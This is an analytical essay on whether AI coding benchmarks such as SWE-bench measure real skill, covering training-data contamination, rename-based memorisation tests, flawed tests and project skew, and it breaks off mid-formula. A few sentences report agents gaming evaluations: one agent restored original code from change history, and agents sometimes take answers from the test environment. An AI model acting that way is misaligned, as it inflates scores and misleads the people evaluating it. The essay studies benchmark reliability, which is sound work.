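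Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* left out the model's CursorBench score. Cursor explained in a footnote that an earlier snapshot of its codebase had accidentally gone into the training data, which gave Grok 4.5 an advantage on the benchmark. Cursor did not know how large the advantage was. It removed the snapshot from the data for future models and began a larger update of the benchmark. By Grok 4.7, Cursor was reporting a score again, 48.6% on CursorBench 4.1.

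According to Cursor, the training data included the codebase but not the benchmark's tasks or answers. Some of the benefit may have come from ordinary familiarity with the project, but the codebase snapshot could also have contained later versions of code that a task asks the model to write.

The same announcement says that Grok 4.5 trained on trillions of tokens of data about how people and AI agents work with code in Cursor. Some of that code may well have been private. Testing a closed chatbot on private code also means sending the code to the company that runs the chatbot, or to a cloud provider, so the secrecy of the test depends on what the recipient does with the code. Cursor could discover its mistake because it owned the code and had access to the training data. A start-up that sold its repository to Scale has no such access and would have to rely on the AI companies to tell it if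 its code had ended up in a model.

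## Do scores fall when familiar code is rewritten?

A researcher can also disguise code that a model has probably seen. In the Defects4J bug Math-70, the faulty line `return solve(min, max)` leaves out the function `f`. If we rename everything consistently, the faulty line could become `return locate(low, high)` and the repair `return locate(curve, low, high)`. The program behaves as before and still has the bug. A model that derives the repair from the code should still add the missing argument, while a model that repeats the original repair, `return solve(f, min, max)`, will produce code that doesn't compile.

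Researchers call such a rewrite semantics-preserving because it changes the text of a program but not what the program does. Comparing a model's results on the two versions is a form of metamorphic testing, which checks whether results that should agree do agree. This comparison uses the same bugs both times, unlike a comparison with fresh tasks. But a lower score on the rewritten version suggests that the model memorized the original code only if the rewrite would not also lower the score of a model that had never seen the code.

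### A trial with two methods

Sallou and colleagues recommended this kind of testing and tried it on a very small scale. They asked ChatGPT-3.5 to write tests for two faulty Defects4J methods, Math-5 and Chart-11, and queried it ten times for each. They then removed the explanatory comments and renamed each method and its inputs with ordinary English words. In Math-5, for example, `reciprocal` became `complementary`.

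For Chart-11, the tests covered about as many branches as before (p = 0.79, so chance could easily explain the difference), although slightly more of them failed. For Math-5, the tests of the original method covered about 70% of its branches, but the tests of the renamed method never compiled. ChatGPT had called methods and constructors that were not in the prompt.

The prompt contained the method without its surrounding class, so ChatGPT had to know or guess how to create the objects it was testing. It may have recognised `reciprocal` as part of Apache Commons Math and remembered the rest of the class, which would be recall of the library rather than of a bug fix. But the rewrite may also have made the method harder to understand, because `complementary` is a poor synonym for `reciprocal` and the missing comments may have explained what the method does. We can learn almost nothing from two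 methods with opposite results about how often rewriting matters.

### Larger trials on Defects4J

One of the three researchers behind that trial later worked on a much larger one, reported in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* (De Koning, Asgari and colleagues, 2026). Seven models tried to repair Defects4J bugs before and after the code was rewritten, with ten prompts for each version. The rewrites used only changes that people had rated as natural in earlier research, such as replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop or a variable name with a synonym. On bugs that a model had repaired at least once in the original form, its success rate fell by 4 points (GPT-4o) to 16 points (Llama 3.1 8B).

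Choosing the bugs this way exaggerates the fall. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of repairing each bug on any one try. In ten tries per bug, it will repair about 65% of the bugs at least once, and its average success rate on those will be about 15%. We should expect 10% on the rewritten versions even if rewriting made no difference. This could explain much of the result for StarCoder2, which fell from 13.9% to 6.1%. It should matter much less for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which fell from 77% to 72%. It also can't explain the most extreme case, the bug Jsoup-15, which Claude repaired in all ten tries before rewriting and in none afterwards.

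De Koning and colleagues also found that scores fell most for bugs in the files most familiar to each open model, with familiarity measured by negative log-likelihood. This is consistent with memorisation. However, for three of the four open models, the fall grew again for the least familiar files, where memorisation is an unlikely cause.

Scores can fall much further when the rewritten code looks odd. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair*, renamed variables and changed loops, and also inserted code that never runs and wrapped conditions in double negatives. Across 11 open models, the average number of correctly repaired Defects4J bugs fell from 78 to 40. Many of the failed patches edited the inserted code or the double negatives instead of the bug. Being distracted by such changes is a real weakness, but it provides little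 evidence about whether the models had memorised the original repairs.

### Disguising a whole repository

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to SWE-bench Verified with a tool called SchrodingerRepo. They first tested what the models could recall without seeing any code. Human experts divided each issue into pieces, from general to specific, and gave the model the task's identifier and a few pieces. After each round, the experts checked its answer for correct details that were not in the prompt, then either revealed more of the issue or asked for a more concrete answer.

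The experts distinguished between recall of file or function names, the logic of the repair, and details from the patch or tests. Every model showed evidence of leakage on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled patch or test details on more than 18%. The 65% figure probably overstates recall, because a model can often guess a file name from the issue. In Liang and colleagues' experiment, models named a correct file for about half of the newer issues too. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the 18% figure, though some short repairs are obvious from the issue.

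SchrodingerRepo then disguises each task at four levels. At Level 1, a language model rewords the issue, a second model checks that no requirement is missing, and an engineer reviews the result. Level 2 renames the project's own files, modules, classes and functions. Software splits each name into words and replaces each word the same way throughout. For example, `QuerySet`, Django's class for the results of a database query, becomes `LedgerSuite`, and `Query` becomes `Ledger` in other names. The stored code stays the same. Software translates what the tested model reads into the new names and translates its commands back before running them.

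Level 3 changes the order of functions and classes within a file, without moving anything ahead of code it depends on. Level 4 rewrites the code around the bug in a different form. To limit costs, Chen and colleagues applied these two levels only to files or passages related to the gold patch.

They also checked that each disguised task was still the same unsolved task. At Levels 3 and 4, they kept a rewritten repository only if the tests that had passed still passed and the tests for the bug still failed. Reviewers compared 100 random tasks at each level with the originals. These checks are sensible, but they can miss a fault introduced by the rewriting. If the new fault is in the function that is already broken, the bug's tests will fail as before.

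The table gives resolved rates from single attempts. Chen and colleagues averaged the rates for disguised tasks over three versions of each task.

| Model | Original | Level 1: issue reworded | Level 2: names changed | Level 3: order changed | Level 4: code rewritten | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 43.4% | 44.6% | 35.6% |
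| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 72.0% | 70.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 56.7% | – | – | – | – | 42.3% |

With all four levels of rewriting applied, scores fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points. Gemini's score fell the most, but it attempted only the 300 tasks with the most evidence of leakage, so we can't compare its fall directly with the others. Renaming caused most of the decline, accounting for all 6.0 points for DeepSeek and 7.4 of the 8.4 points for GPT-5.1.

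On the disguised tasks, GPT-5.4-mini also took 76% more actions and DeepSeek 116% more. For both, over 80% of the extra actions went into exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, the bug was that Django overwrote a user-defined method. With the original names, the model searched one folder for `get_.*_display` and soon found the faulty line. With the new names, it listed directories, read tests and configuration files, and built a small example to confirm what the code did. It took 217 actions instead of 37 and submitted the same patch.

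### Would rewriting make unseen code harder too?

These falls could simply mean that `LedgerSuite` is harder to work with than `QuerySet`. To test this, Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini on 110 SWE-rebench tasks that were newer than the model. It resolved 17.27% of them with the original code and exactly the same share with all four levels of disguise. If rewriting made every task harder, the score should have fallen here too. We can estimate the effect of familiarity by subtracting one fall from the other, a calculation known as a difference in differences:

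effect of familiarity = (original − rewritten on familiar tasks) − (original − rewritten on unfamiliar tasks)

For GPT-5.4-mini, this gives (46.8 − 35.6) − (17.3 − 17.3) = 11.2 points. The disguise also added less work on the new tasks, where the number of actions rose by only 8% and the amount of text the model read by 22%, compared with 76% and 255% on SWE-bench Verified.

This control makes the study much more convincing than a fall in scores alone would, but it is small. GPT-5.4-mini resolved only 19 of the 110 new tasks. If the disguise had reduced its successes by the same proportion as on SWE-bench Verified, about a quarter, it would have resolved four or five fewer. Ordinary variation between runs could hide a loss of that size. Chen and colleagues also ran the control on only one model, so we don't know whether the disguise would have lowered the other three models' scores on new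 tasks.

In *ALIAS*, Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues (2026) tested how renaming affects models' success rates while controlling which tasks the models were fine-tuned on. The tasks used TLA+, a language in which engineers describe how a system should behave so that software can check the design for errors. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, each on a different half of 111 tasks, and did the same with Gemma 4, so for every task, one copy of each model had trained on it and the other had not. On tasks outside a copy's fine-tuning data, renaming lowered the success rate by 4.9 points for Qwen and 1.3 points for Gemma, though the drop for Gemma could be due to chance.

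Bisharat and colleagues conclude that a fall in scores after renaming cannot by itself show memorisation. However, the original Qwen and Gemma models may have seen these public TLA+ files in pre-training, so some of the fall could still come from memorised code becoming less recognisable. The replacement names were also random strings such as `Octvcq`, which may be harder to work with than `LedgerSuite`.

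Bisharat and colleagues also found that, for 78 of the 111 tasks, the checking software looked for exact names that the task description never mentioned. A model might guess a conventional name such as `TypeOK`, but it could not guess a replacement such as `Octvcq`. Under this scoring, renaming cut Claude Opus 4.8's success rate from 28% to 18%. When they instead scored the behaviour of the answers, which they could do for 90 tasks, its rate fell by only 3.1 points and GPT-5's did not fall.

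The next table applies the difference in differences to all three studies. The unfamiliar tasks in De Koning and colleagues' study come from GitBug-Java. A negative fall means the score rose.

| Study | Model | Fall on familiar tasks | Fall on less familiar tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2 | 0.0 | 11.2 |
| De Koning and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.9 | −0.3 | 5.2 |
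| De Koning and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.0 | −1.8 | 5.8 |
| De Koning and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | 5.8 | 8.7 | −2.9 |
| Bisharat and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 8.2 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Bisharat and colleagues | Gemma 4 31B | 4.9 | 1.3 | 3.6 |

Five of the six differences are positive, so familiarity probably contributes to these scores, but the size of its effect is very uncertain. De Koning and colleagues had only 15 to 37 repairable GitBug-Java bugs per model, and those bugs date from before the models' training cutoffs, so some may not have been new to the models. The differences for Qwen and Gemma are small enough to be due to chance.

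### What the models lose with the names

A name may help a model recall code from its training data, or it may show what the code is for. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, found evidence of both. GPT-4o correctly described one Python class as a Minesweeper game, but after the names were changed, it could only describe the code line by line. A human reader might well have the same trouble.

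Le and colleagues tested whether models were recalling memorized answers by giving programs new inputs and asking the models to predict the output. On LiveCodeBench programs with their original names, GPT-4o gave the output for the old input 13 times. It did so five times when the names were hard to tell apart and twice when they were misleading. This is more direct evidence of recall than a falling score, because a model that traced the program on the new input would rarely arrive at the old output. But the numbers are small, and DeepSeek V3 never made this mistake on those programs.

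Changing the form of the code while keeping most names has a weaker effect on recent models. In *A Jagged Frontier*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested four models in two harnesses on 54 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, with 20 runs on the original code and 20 on rewritten versions. They swapped the branches of `if` statements, renamed local variables and added unused code, some of it containing words from the issue to mislead searches. The resolved rate fell by at most 6.7 points, and the fall was statistically significant in six of 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of the largest fall.

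The size of the drop also depended on the harness. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 points in one harness and 5.5 in the other. Its training data were the same in both, so memorization alone can't explain how much a model loses. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 found the added code in the project's change history and restored the original version before fixing the bug.

*RepoMirage* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made deeper changes to SWE-bench Verified. It routed imports through chains of four extra files, placed decoys near the file that needed fixing, and moved constants into separate data files. Across eight models, the average resolved rate fell from 66.8% to 49.8%, while the average number of files a model opened rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The paper attributes the fall to weak reasoning across files rather than to models losing the benefit of memorized code. That is the more natural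 explanation here, since a programmer new to the project would also have to work harder to trace the import chains.

Chen and colleagues' results are easier to explain by the models' familiarity with the projects than by recitation of gold patches. Rewriting the code around the bug lowered scores by only 1.2 to 2.8 points, while renaming lowered them by at least 6.0 and mostly made the code harder to find. The models could still be recalling the answers, though, because a model could remember the idea of a fix and adapt it to rewritten code. The control can't separate familiarity from recall either, because its tasks are both newer and largely from other projects. New Django issues would be a better test. If renaming lowered scores on those too, it would be removing the models' access to knowledge of Django that still helps its maintainers, and the fall would overstate how much the benchmark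 score was inflated.

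## Do the benchmark's tests measure whether the problem was solved?

Researchers usually assume that a patch has solved the problem if it passes the benchmark's tests. SWE-bench takes its tests from the pull request that originally fixed the issue. The programmers who wrote them were checking one fix and had little reason to consider other ways to repair the bug. Such tests can reject a patch that solves the problem or accept one that doesn't.

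Let c be the share of tasks for which a model's patch is correct, r the share of its correct patches that the tests reject, and a the share of its wrong patches that they accept. Then:

score = c × (1 − r) + (1 − c) × a

Suppose a model solves 70% of the tasks, and the tests reject 10% of correct patches (r) and accept 20% of incorrect ones (a). The model scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 69%. This is close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error nearly cancel, even though the tests misjudged 13% of the patches.

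### Tests that reject correct work

Pylint, which checks Python code for mistakes, includes pyreverse, a tool that draws diagrams of a program's classes. A user filed an issue saying that pyreverse ignored type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix put part of the work into a new function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name but the issue never mentions. If a model solves the problem inside an existing function, or gives its new function another name, the import fails and none of the tests in that file run.

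One SymPy task comes from a pull request that fixed three separate faults in `nthroot_mod`, a function for modular arithmetic. The task describes only one of the faults, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described fault and failed on the other two.

OpenAI published both examples in February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same. Its audit covered the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and at least six engineers reviewed each task. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required details of one implementation. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the description did not mention, and the other seven had different problems.

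The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because o3 kept failing them. Unfair tests make repeated failure more likely, so this rate can't be extended to the whole benchmark. The audit does support a minimum of 82 flawed tasks out of 500, or 16.4%. It was also poorly suited to finding tests that are too easy to pass, since o3 would have solved most of those tasks consistently and OpenAI would not have reviewed them.

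These flaws had survived the 2024 screening, which removed 68.3% of the tasks that developers examined, according to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026). *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that Xia and colleagues read the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite and found the problem there too, with 10% lacking information a solver would need, such as a required name or an exact string.

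Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, looked for such tests across whole benchmarks, not only in tasks that models had failed. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the task description and the tests, but not the repository or the human fix. Each model had to imagine competent developers who had each written a correct fix after reading only the description, then judge whether every one of those fixes would pass the tests. Aggarwal and Hu flagged a task if both models answered no.

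One flagged task concerns Django's date-picking form, which crashed if a user submitted an enormous year. The request in the issue was to stop the crash, but the test requires the form to return the exact text `0-0-0`. A fix that returns the submitted values, as the form already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but fail the test.

The two models flagged 117 tasks in SWE-bench Verified (23%) and 258 of the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro (35%). In a check on tasks whose quality was already known, they had flagged 89% of the unfair tasks and 4% of the fair ones. They probably flag more than 4% of fair tasks in general, because the fair tasks in that check were unusually clear. Three human annotators had approved each one, and at least 90% of the leading agents had solved it. Models can also miss unfair tests. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a Django task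 whose tests require the exact wording of a warning, which the issue doesn't give. A model judged those tests adequate until it was shown lessons from earlier human reviews.

Aggarwal and Hu therefore checked their flags by running code. They had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the unstated requirements in the flagged tasks' tests, then regraded 2,186 patches from the 30 leading entries on SWE-bench Verified that had failed the original tests. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Loosening any test will let more patches through, so they also forced the model to loosen the tests of tasks that neither judge had flagged. Only 29% of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. The difference is good evidence that the flags identify real defects. But since 29% passed even on unflagged tasks, some of the patches in the 61% may be wrong.

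Repairs to Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, show that faulty tasks can make pass rates too low or too high. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the pass rate on one task rose from 5% to 80% after its maintainers revised it. On another, the rate fell from 53% to 37% because the old checking software had accepted wrong outputs.

### Tests that accept wrong work

Seaborn, the chart library, has a function that fits a curve to pairs of x and y values. In one SWE-bench task, the model must make this function handle missing data. The original test covers only the case where both x and y have missing values. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately, then raised an error if the two lists had different lengths. The patch passed the test but would fail on any data with missing values in x alone.

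*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found this patch by having GPT-4o write extra tests for each task and running them on both the human fix and the agents' patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were at fault. They judged the tests inadequate in 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 (15.7%) were wrong.

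They also found errors in the software that reads the test results. Django prints some results over two lines, and the software mistook the second line for the name of a test. In one task, it recorded the comment "Regression for #9362" as a test. Such mistakes affected the lists of required tests in 271 of the 500 tasks and allowed 79 wrong patches to pass.

*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a later project led by the same researcher, produced a much larger estimate. The team first had a model write tests for the code that a fix affects, then had a model write deliberately faulty patches that would still pass, and used those patches to design further tests. This strengthened the tests for half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of 11,041 patches from the 30 leading entries that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (19.8%) failed the new ones. The leading entry's score fell from 78.8%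 to 62.2%.

| Entry on SWE-bench Verified | Original score | Score with *UTBoost* tests | Score with *SWE-ABS* tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 77.8% | 62.2% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 76.8% | 65.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 75.6% | 61.2% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 76.2% | 63.8% |

The two sets of tests give estimates of score inflation that differ by a factor of ten or more. The smaller estimate is close to a minimum, because a patch counted as wrong only if GPT-4o wrote a test that exposed the error. The larger one could be too high. *SWE-ABS* calls all the rejected patches incorrect, but its main example is debatable. The issue asks Django's developers to pass a PostgreSQL password to another program through an environment variable. The human fix also converts the password to text. An added test supplies a password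 that is not text, such as a whole number, and 25 patches without the conversion fail. A careful programmer might include the conversion, but the issue, as the paper summarises it, doesn't mention passwords that aren't text, so Aggarwal and Hu's imaginary developers might well leave it out. If many of the added tests are like this one, some of the rejected 19.8% is correct work.

The paper includes safeguards against this. A model looks for tests tied too closely to the human fix and generalises them. Three models also vote on whether each artificial patch is equivalent to the human one, and another model loosens tests that reject an equivalent patch. These steps should reduce the problem, though they rely heavily on models' judgment, whereas the smaller study relied on two people.

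Wang and colleagues compared how patches behave. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* (2026) cites their work as showing, through generated tests and manual analysis, that passing a benchmark's tests does not guarantee a correct patch. The manual analysis is essential because an agent's patch can behave differently from the human one in a situation that the issue doesn't mention, and both can be acceptable.

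We can combine the estimates of the two kinds of error to correct the average score. The 30 entries in *SWE-ABS* averaged 73.6%. The stronger tests lower that by 14.6 points, and counting the patches that passed Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests would add back about 9 points per entry, for an average of about 68%. In the formula above, r would be about 13% and a about 45%, so the original tests would be accepting nearly half of the wrong patches that agents submit. The share may be this high because agents usually test their work before submitting it, so the wrong patches that remain tend to have errors that are hard to notice. The calculation is rough because the two teams may have used different lists of 30 entries, and a patch that passes the loosened tests might fail the stronger ones.

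A correct patch can also be weak evidence of the model's skill if the issue gave away the answer. In 2024, Aleithan and colleagues found solutions in SWE-bench issue reports and comments, as well as inadequate tests. The problem remains even in benchmarks prepared more carefully. For SWE-bench Pro, people wrote requirements for each task, and in one task from Tutanota, an e-mail program, these told the agent which error-handling block to update around which function call. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, classified 22 of the 731 public tasks mainly as leaks of this kind. Better tests would not fix these tasks, because a correct patch should pass.

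### When a model can pass only by remembering or guessing

Having already seen the fix helps a model more when the tests are unfair. A capable model can pass a fair task whether or not it has seen the fix. But if the tests require a name that the issue never gives, a model that hasn't seen the fix will probably choose another name and fail, even if it reasons well, while a model that remembers the fix will pass.

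The Django task that requires the parameter `edit_only` is the clearest case. GPT-5.2 recalled roughly when Django added the parameter, then noted that the code it had been given might predate the change and that the hidden tests would check the new behaviour. It therefore used information about Django's later history to infer what the tests would check. A programmer who built the same feature under a different name would have solved the problem equally well but received a score of zero.

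It is hard to say how often this happens, because models pass many flawed tasks. OpenAI described the 82 tasks it identified as flawed as extremely difficult or impossible for even the most capable model or person. Vals AI reported a score of 97% for Claude Opus 5, which means the model failed only about 15 tasks in the whole benchmark. Even if all of those were flawed tasks, it passed about 67 of the 82.

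Claude Opus 5 may not have remembered all 67 fixes, because some of the unstated names and values can be guessed. For example, the Pylint test imports `get_annotation` on the same line as `get_visibility`, so anyone following that naming style might guess the right name. Aggarwal and Hu give further evidence of guessing. The two judges in their check wrongly flagged four of the fair tasks, each of which had a real gap in its description, such as an unstated list order or error message. Nearly all the leading agents still passed these tasks, apparently because they tend to make the same choices as the original programmers.

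The 30 leading entries resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks, against 88% of the rest. Difficulty explains only part of this gap, which was more than 50 points at every level of difficulty. The 31% is about 36 tasks per entry, or seven points of the total score. In each of those passes, the model could have guessed well, followed the project's conventions or recalled the fix from its training data. Testing models with training cutoffs before the fix would help to separate recall from the other two explanations. If those models also choose `get_annotation`, the name is easy to guess.

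### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-bench Pro, whose task descriptions include requirements and the names of new functions. The best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks was already rising by then, and went from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI audited the benchmark in July 2026, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and retracted its recommendation.

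An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious based on their descriptions, their tests and the models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these tasks in two ways. In one review, AI agents examined each task, with access to its repository and the ability to run its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks. In the other, five engineers judged each task, and they found 249. The main flaws were overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted something the tests required, misleading descriptions, and overly lenient tests.

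A model should be able to pass the sound tasks by skill and the tasks with lenient tests by skill or luck. The highest score it could reach on those alone is lower than the best score that models actually achieved:

| | AI agents and a researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tasks | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Tasks with tests that are too lenient | 4.1% | 9.4% |
| Highest score from these tasks alone | 76.7% | 75.3% |
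| Best reported score | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| Passes left to explain | 3.6 points (26 tasks) | 5.0 points (36 tasks) |

So if the labels are right, the best model must have passed at least 26 tasks with strict tests or faulty descriptions. The real number is probably higher, since this minimum assumes that it passed every sound task. The model may have guessed the missing details, inferred them from the project's conventions or remembered them. Some of these tasks may also have been sound. The reviewers disagreed about the kind of flaw in about a quarter of cases, and a strong model might find a clue in the repository that they missed. Agents also sometimes obtain an answer from the test environment instead of working it out. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for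 that reason.

Other reviewers of the same tasks reached different totals. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable and criticizes some tests for accepting only the exact class names the maintainers chose. In October 2026, Dan and colleagues, at Scale AI and Reflection AI, released a revised version of the benchmark after repairing 391 tasks and discarding 89. Those 480 tasks are 66% of the original, but this figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because for nearly half of them the only specific change was to the files that run and read the tests. Unstated requirements were the main defect in 141 tasks, or 19% of the original.

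In one of these tasks, from the security scanner Vuls, the instructions said to use the name of an application's folder if no other name was available. Two agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the test expected `Sample` because the human fix removed the ending. The revised instructions mention that the ending is removed. The team checked each revision of this kind by giving the revised instructions to an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix, and kept the revision only if that engineer's solution passed. They did not rewrite tests to match the instructions, and they discarded tasks where the test was at fault. One discarded task, from the program Flipt, had tests so weak that a function for reading stored data could pass by always reporting that it had found nothing.

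Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks. This suggests that few of them are unfair to it, but the score is weaker evidence of its skill than a similar score on the original issues would be, because adding a requirement to the instructions makes a task easier as well as fairer. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* makes the general point that solving a problem from a prepared specification is different from solving it from the original issue. The team's search for faults may also have favoured Claude Opus 5. In one check, they examined the failures of Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 to determine whether the model or the task was to blame. An unfair task that Claude Opus 5 failed was therefore more likely to be repaired or removed than one that only models other than these two had failed.

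### Can flawed tests still rank models correctly?

Someone might use a resolved rate of 64% to claim that a model can solve about two-thirds of such problems, or that it is better than a model that scores 60%. Flawed tests can invalidate the first claim, about the model's level, without invalidating the second, about its ranking.

A benchmark might have 400 fair tasks and 100 unfair ones that require a name the task doesn't state. Model A solves 80% of the fair tasks and Model B solves 75%. If neither passes any unfair tasks, A scores 64% and B scores 60%. Both scores understate the models' skill but rank them correctly. If B instead passes 30 of the unfair tasks because it memorized the required names, it scores 66% and overtakes A, although A is still better at programming.

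Pass rates can depend heavily on the threshold for passing. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on everyday digital work outside software engineering, scores each result and counts it as a pass if the score is above a chosen threshold. At a threshold of 75%, 54% of all runs passed, but at 95% only 7% did. The order of the 19 systems changed much less. Its rank correlation with the order at the benchmark's normal threshold of 85% was still 0.87, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation.

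Better tests for SWE-bench Verified have a similar effect. According to the conference slides for *SWE-ABS*, the rank correlation between the old and new rankings of the top 30 entries was 0.98 with the earlier *UTBoost* tests and 0.82 with the stronger *SWE-ABS* tests. The slides also report that all 30 entries changed rank. Strong entries mostly stayed strong, however, and the entries were so close together that a handful of tasks could move one of them several places.

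Near the top of the ranking, though, the order means very little. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined a ranking in which the two leading entries had each resolved 396 tasks and six more were within 14 tasks of them. It found too little evidence to separate any of the 29 pairs of entries it compared. Dong et al. (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, found the top ten entries statistically tied and within 3.6 points of one another, compared with 19.2 points in September 2024. Stronger tests rejected between 10.8% and 23.2% of passing patches, depending on the entry, so the error varies between entries by far more than the gaps that determine their ranks. Unfair tests also affect entries unequally. If Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests were used for scoring, one entry would gain 33 tasks and another 60, a difference of 5.4 points.

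METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) takes the compatible position that benchmarks can be used to compare models, but their scores are difficult to translate into real-world ability. On SWE-bench Pro V2, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 87.2%, so a reader can be confident that Opus 5 is better at tasks of this kind. But the 0.3-point difference between Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 is only two tasks out of 642.

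## Do results from a few open-source projects hold for other software work?

If a model had never seen any of the SWE-bench tasks and the tests judged every patch correctly, its resolved rate would be a sound measure of how well it fixes those bugs. An insurance company that wants help with a Java billing system would still have to decide how much to infer from results on a dozen Python projects.

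### What SWE-bench Verified contains

The identifier of every SWE-bench task begins with the name of its project, so anyone can count how the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified divide among the 12 projects:

| Project | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Django (websites) | 231 | 46.2% |
| SymPy (algebra) | 75 | 15.0% |
| Sphinx (documentation) | 44 | 8.8% |
| Matplotlib (charts) | 34 | 6.8% |
| scikit-learn (machine learning) | 32 | 6.4% |
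| Astropy and xarray (scientific data) | 22 each | 8.8% |
| pytest (running tests) | 19 | 3.8% |
| Pylint, Requests, Seaborn and Flask | 10, 8, 2 and 1 | 4.2% |

Django's share is even larger than the 37% it has in the full SWE-bench. A model that resolves 80% of the Django tasks and 60% of the tasks from every other project will score 69%, nine points higher than its score on 11 of the 12 projects. If each project counted equally, it would score 62%.

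Most of the tasks are also small. The developers who screened them for OpenAI estimated how long each fix would take an experienced engineer who knew the project. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025), an analysis for Epoch AI, compares these estimates with the size of the gold patches. Fixes estimated to take under 15 minutes make up 39% of the benchmark and change five lines on average. Those estimated to take between 15 minutes and an hour make up another 52% and change 14 lines on average. Only three tasks were estimated to take more than four hours.

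The estimates may be too low. Brand and Denain cite a small trial by the research organisation METR, in which engineers needed 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes for four fixes that had been estimated at 15 minutes. Even so, few of these tasks would take an engineer a full week, and few involve building something new. Amazon found that 87% were bug fixes, 9% were feature requests and 4% were refactorings, which reorganise code without changing what it does.

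Much of this follows from how the tasks were chosen. The rule that each pull request must change the project's tests favours small, isolated repairs, and OpenAI's screening then removed vague issues. A request for a new feature, where the programmer must first work out what the customer wants, would rarely pass both steps.

Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier, and one Django task concerns the move from Python 2 to Python 3. Many companies maintain old code, so such tasks are realistic, but a high score is weaker evidence about projects that use newer Python features.

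In June 2025, Brand and Denain estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were flawed. They examined 40 of the 85 tasks that none of five leading entries could solve, and judged 14 of those 40 invalid. After an audit in 2026, OpenAI put the share of flawed tasks at 16.4% or more.

Brand and Denain also disagree with Aleithan and colleagues, who criticised SWE-bench because some issues contain a suggested fix. They reply that real bug reports often contain one, and that many projects ask for one. This is a good defence of the benchmark's external validity, since someone who brings a bug to a chatbot may also suggest a fix, but it doesn't remove the doubt about construct validity.

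### Why 500 tasks count for fewer

Readers usually judge the precision of a score from the number of tasks. For a resolved rate p on n independent tasks, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.7 and n = 500, the standard error is 2.0 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 66% to 74%.

But tasks from one project are not independent. The Django tasks share a codebase, a set of conventions and a way of writing tests, so a model that does well on some of them will probably do well on the rest. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, between the results of two tasks from the same project. It is 0 if the tasks have no more in common than tasks from different projects, and 1 if a project's tasks always pass or fail together. When every project supplies m tasks, the correlation multiplies the square of the standard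 error by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

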